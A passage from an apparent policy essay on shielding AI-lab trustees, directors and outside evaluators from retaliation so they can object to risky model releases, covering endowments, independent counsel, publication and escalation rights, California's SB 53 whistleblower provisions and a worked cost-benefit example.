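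The board has kept criticizing Meta since then. In October it objected to Meta's removal of posts about the "No Kings" protests against Trump (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). The trust therefore seems to have protected members' freedom to disagree in individual cases, but not the board's future.

An endowment would solve the renewal problem. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, $125 million would provide $5 million a year indefinitely. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford that. The fund would have to avoid holding the lab's shares to stay independent.

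### Lawyers and legal costs

An overseer considering an objection needs a lawyer who does not work for management. A director with no one else to ask might have believed the company lawyer who pressed Helen Toner to leave OpenAI's board. Separate advice removes unfounded fears about the personal consequences of objecting, and it can raise *q* by helping the overseer use the right procedure. Since 2002, American law has let the audit committees of listed companies hire their own lawyers and required the companies to pay. A lab could give its trustees and safety committee the same right.

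The arrangement can fail if management chooses the law firm or the firm hopes for other work from the lab. Lawyers may also advise caution because silence is easier to defend. An overseer should be able to hire a firm without the lab's permission.

Advancement is a separate protection that covers legal bills as they arrive. The recipient promises to repay the money if a court later finds they were not entitled to it.

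The right to advancement also has to survive the director's departure. In a 2008 case involving the chemical company Troy, a Delaware court let a board remove former directors' right to advancement by changing the bylaws after one had left and before the company sued him. Delaware changed its law the following year, so a company can no longer withdraw the right after the events in dispute unless its rules already allowed this. A new director should check whether the company's rules do.

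Advancement mainly helps people who are being sued. It may not pay for an overseer's own lawsuit over an unfair dismissal, the kind Slaughter and Bedoya brought. Like indemnification, it is also worth little if the lab is bankrupt.

Evaluators do not get these rights automatically, so they need them in their contracts. Charnock and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a promise by the lab not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope or over findings reported through the agreed process. This promise binds only the lab, so a manager could still sue for defamation if a report accused them of lying.

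### Publishing and going over management's head

A right to publish raises *q* for overseers who have no vote, and what they publish proves that they objected. Escalation also raises *q*, by taking a concern to someone with the power to act on it.

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues recommended terms for evaluators that combine the two:

- Evaluators control the text of their reports and publish detailed ones at least every quarter, including any recommendations that the lab has not yet addressed.
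- The lab can remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Evaluators state whether redactions materially affect their conclusions.
- The lab publishes which recommendations it will adopt, when, and why it has declined the others.
- A named senior employee is responsible for the lab's response.
- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee.

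They also want evaluators to be able to send a government body a largely unredacted report in exceptional cases. They accept that labs may refuse this as long as embedded assessments are voluntary.

Existing arrangements fall short of these terms. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents in March 2026, Anthropic fixed one serious bug within 24 hours, but METR's public report described no formal procedure for when the company refused. In the later investigation at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

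Meta has much less control over what its board publishes. It gets about three days to check some decisions for personal information, and it cannot edit their substance. AI labs have more secrets to protect, so they need a broader right to redact, but they could let a neutral expert settle disputes.

Charnock and colleagues discuss one compromise, an exit clause that would let a lab block a report as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. This might persuade a nervous lab to admit evaluators. But the lab would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst, and a bare statement that a review happened could wrongly reassure readers.

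Directors and trustees generally can't publish confidential board business. A lab could let them release a short objection after an independent lawyer removes trade secrets. Few labs are likely to agree, because a public objection from a director would alarm investors far more than one from an evaluator.

Escalating to a government works only if officials can act on the warning. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no breach of the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear power to make a lab change its behaviour. An evaluator should find out in advance which official, if any, could delay a release.

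### Whistleblower law

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does not protect most independent overseers. LawAI explains that its whistleblower provisions cover employees but not contractors, board members or outside evaluators. One version of the bill would have covered contractors too, according to a California Legislature analysis. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors and non-executive directors who report breaches of EU law.

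Any employee of a covered lab is protected when reporting a suspected violation of the law, including a false statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risks. Employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a serious danger that breaks no law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer may know that a safeguard is broken without being able to show that the failure could cause harm on that scale.

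The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the bigger deterrent.

SB 53 helps directors mainly by giving them information. Large labs must let a limited group of employees report concerns anonymously. Each month, the labs must tell anyone who made a report what they are doing about it, and at least once a quarter they must show reports and responses to their officers and directors. The statute, as published by FindLaw, makes an exception where the report accuses one of those officers or directors.

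These reports raise *q*, because a director who has an engineer's warning no longer depends only on management's account. They also make silence riskier, since a director who received the warning cannot later claim ignorance. But a lab could release a major model between quarterly reports. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they would have to rely on the directors to pass the warnings on.

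A contract can fill some of the gaps. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators who report serious risks to the authorities to be protected from retaliation by both the lab and their own employer. Protection from the lab matters more, because the lab could otherwise respond to a report by ending the evaluator's access.

### Bans on later employment

If overseers are temporarily banned from working for the lab after they leave their role, they have no immediate job there to lose by speaking out. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could wait before joining a lab they had assessed or one of its competitors, but warn that this could make recruitment harder.

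A one-year ban would cost the hypothetical evaluator described earlier about $1.55 million, and few nonprofits could afford to compensate them for it. A retired official who never wanted a job at a lab would lose nothing. Bans therefore suit trustees and directors better than evaluators, and a ban might have kept Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving directly from Anthropic's trust to the company.

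Partial pay during the ban is more realistic. Massachusetts, for example, lets employers enforce some non-compete agreements if they pay departing workers at least half their salary. If the lab pays, it should put the money into a separate account at the start. Otherwise, the lab could threaten to withhold the money.

California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from changing jobs. Barring recent overseers from working for the lab would probably require a new law there or a promise by the lab not to hire them. A short ban may also only delay the problem, because a lab can wait a year to reward an overseer.

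### Making dissent ordinary

Dissent is less risky when it is routine. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates, and split votes are common, so people don't take a dissenting vote as a sign that the member is about to resign. Colleagues outvoted Mervyn King several times while he was governor, and he stayed in the job.

Meta's board also treats disagreement as normal. Five members hear a standard case, none may abstain, and if they cannot agree, the published decision includes dissenting views without the members' names. Anonymity protects members from retaliation, but it also prevents them from proving later that they objected, so dissenting does less to shield them from blame.

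A lab could ask every director and trustee for a written view, with reasons and a risk estimate, before each major release. The record would name them but stay confidential unless a court or regulator needed it. This would give dissenters proof that they objected and make it harder for everyone else to avoid taking a position.

A formal channel for dissent does not guarantee that leaders will tolerate it. American diplomats have had an official Dissent Channel since 1971, and its rules forbid retaliation. When about 1,000 of them used it in 2017 to oppose Trump's travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. Dissent can also become less effective when it is frequent. If a director objects to every release, colleagues may stop reading the reasons, which would lower *q*.

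### One problem, two overseers

Suppose an academic trustee and a professional director learn that their lab plans to release a model with a serious flaw. The trustee is paid $100,000 a year and the director $300,000, and both expect to serve two more years. All numbers in this example are hypothetical, and those below are in thousands of dollars.

The trustee and the director each think they would have a 50% chance of losing their post if they objected, so the expected loss of fees is 100 for the trustee and 300 for the director. A reputation for making trouble would cost the director another 300 in lost board seats, but would cost the trustee, a professor, only 50. Each would also spend 100 on a lawyer. The personal cost of objecting is therefore 250 for the trustee and 700 for the director.

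The trustee and the director both think dissent has a 10% chance of working, and both value the resulting change at 1,000. Objecting would also save the trustee from an expected penalty of 100 and the director from one of 150. Speaking up is therefore worth 200 to the trustee (10% of 1,000, plus 100) and 250 to the director, so both stay silent.

Now the lab adds three protections, one at a time. It guarantees the fees for the full two years, even after a dismissal. It pays for separate lawyers as the bills arrive. Finally, it lets overseers take an objection to an outside body that can delay the release, which raises *q* from 10% to 25%.

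| Protections in place | Trustee: benefit and cost | Trustee's choice | Director: benefit and cost | Director's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 and 250 | Silent | 250 and 700 | Silent |
| Guaranteed fees | 200 and 150 | Speaks | 250 and 400 | Silent |
| Guaranteed fees and legal costs | 200 and 50 | Speaks | 250 and 300 | Silent |
| All three | 350 and 50 | Speaks | 400 and 300 | Speaks |

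Guaranteed fees are enough for the trustee. The director needs all three protections, because none of them replaces the lost seats at other companies. An appeal to an outside body might increase that loss, since more people would hear about the dispute. If the loss rose from 300 to more than 400, the director would go back to staying silent.

The guaranteed fees would cost the lab at most $800,000, and only if both overseers lost their posts. Labs may find the outside body much harder to accept, because it takes some control away from management.

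### Can overseers be too well protected?

An overseer who cannot lose the job might wrongly block a useful model over a fear that most experts reject. Caputo accepts that independent safety teams would slow a lab's decisions and use resources that could otherwise help deliver AI's benefits. The right to publish partly addresses this objection, because outsiders can check the overseer's reasoning. Giving overseers the power to delay a model, rather than veto it permanently, also helps. A 30-day delay would give a second team time to repeat the test, and would limit the damage if the first team had made a mistake.

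Protection could also make overseers lazy. Removal for cause can deal with this if neglect of duty counts as a cause, as it does at many agencies. Meta's board pays members each quarter after its staff certify that they did their work, regardless of how they decided. Yoshino and Lemos report that it has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. The members are evidently busy, though some of the recommendations may have been easy for Meta to accept. If an endowment means that a body never needs more money, the body has less reason to prove its worth.

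It is harder to decide whom overseers should answer to. The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to an elected president. A lab's chief executive is not elected, and Caputo argues that independence is justified because a lab's pursuit of profit can diverge from the public good. Overseers are not elected either, but fixed terms at least ensure that they eventually leave, and publishing their reasons lets people judge them. A panel chosen by neither the lab nor the overseers could decide whether there was cause to remove an overseer. Whistleblower protection and advancement do little to settle this question because they protect people without making them answer to anyone.

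No contract can stop employees and investors from siding with management, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. If they reversed the outside body's decisions half the time in the example, the chance that dissent succeeds would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Speaking up would then be worth 275 to the director, less than the cost of 300, though the trustee would still speak.

Some protections can make such a revolt less likely. Overseers who can publish their reasons have a better chance of persuading employees than OpenAI's directors did with their vague announcement. A record of earlier warnings would make a dismissal seem less sudden. A lab could also ask its cloud supplier to promise not to cut off computing power over a safety delay. But employees could still leave for a rival. If the overseers lost and the lab went ahead with the release, guaranteed payment of their fees and legal costs would still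 protect them.
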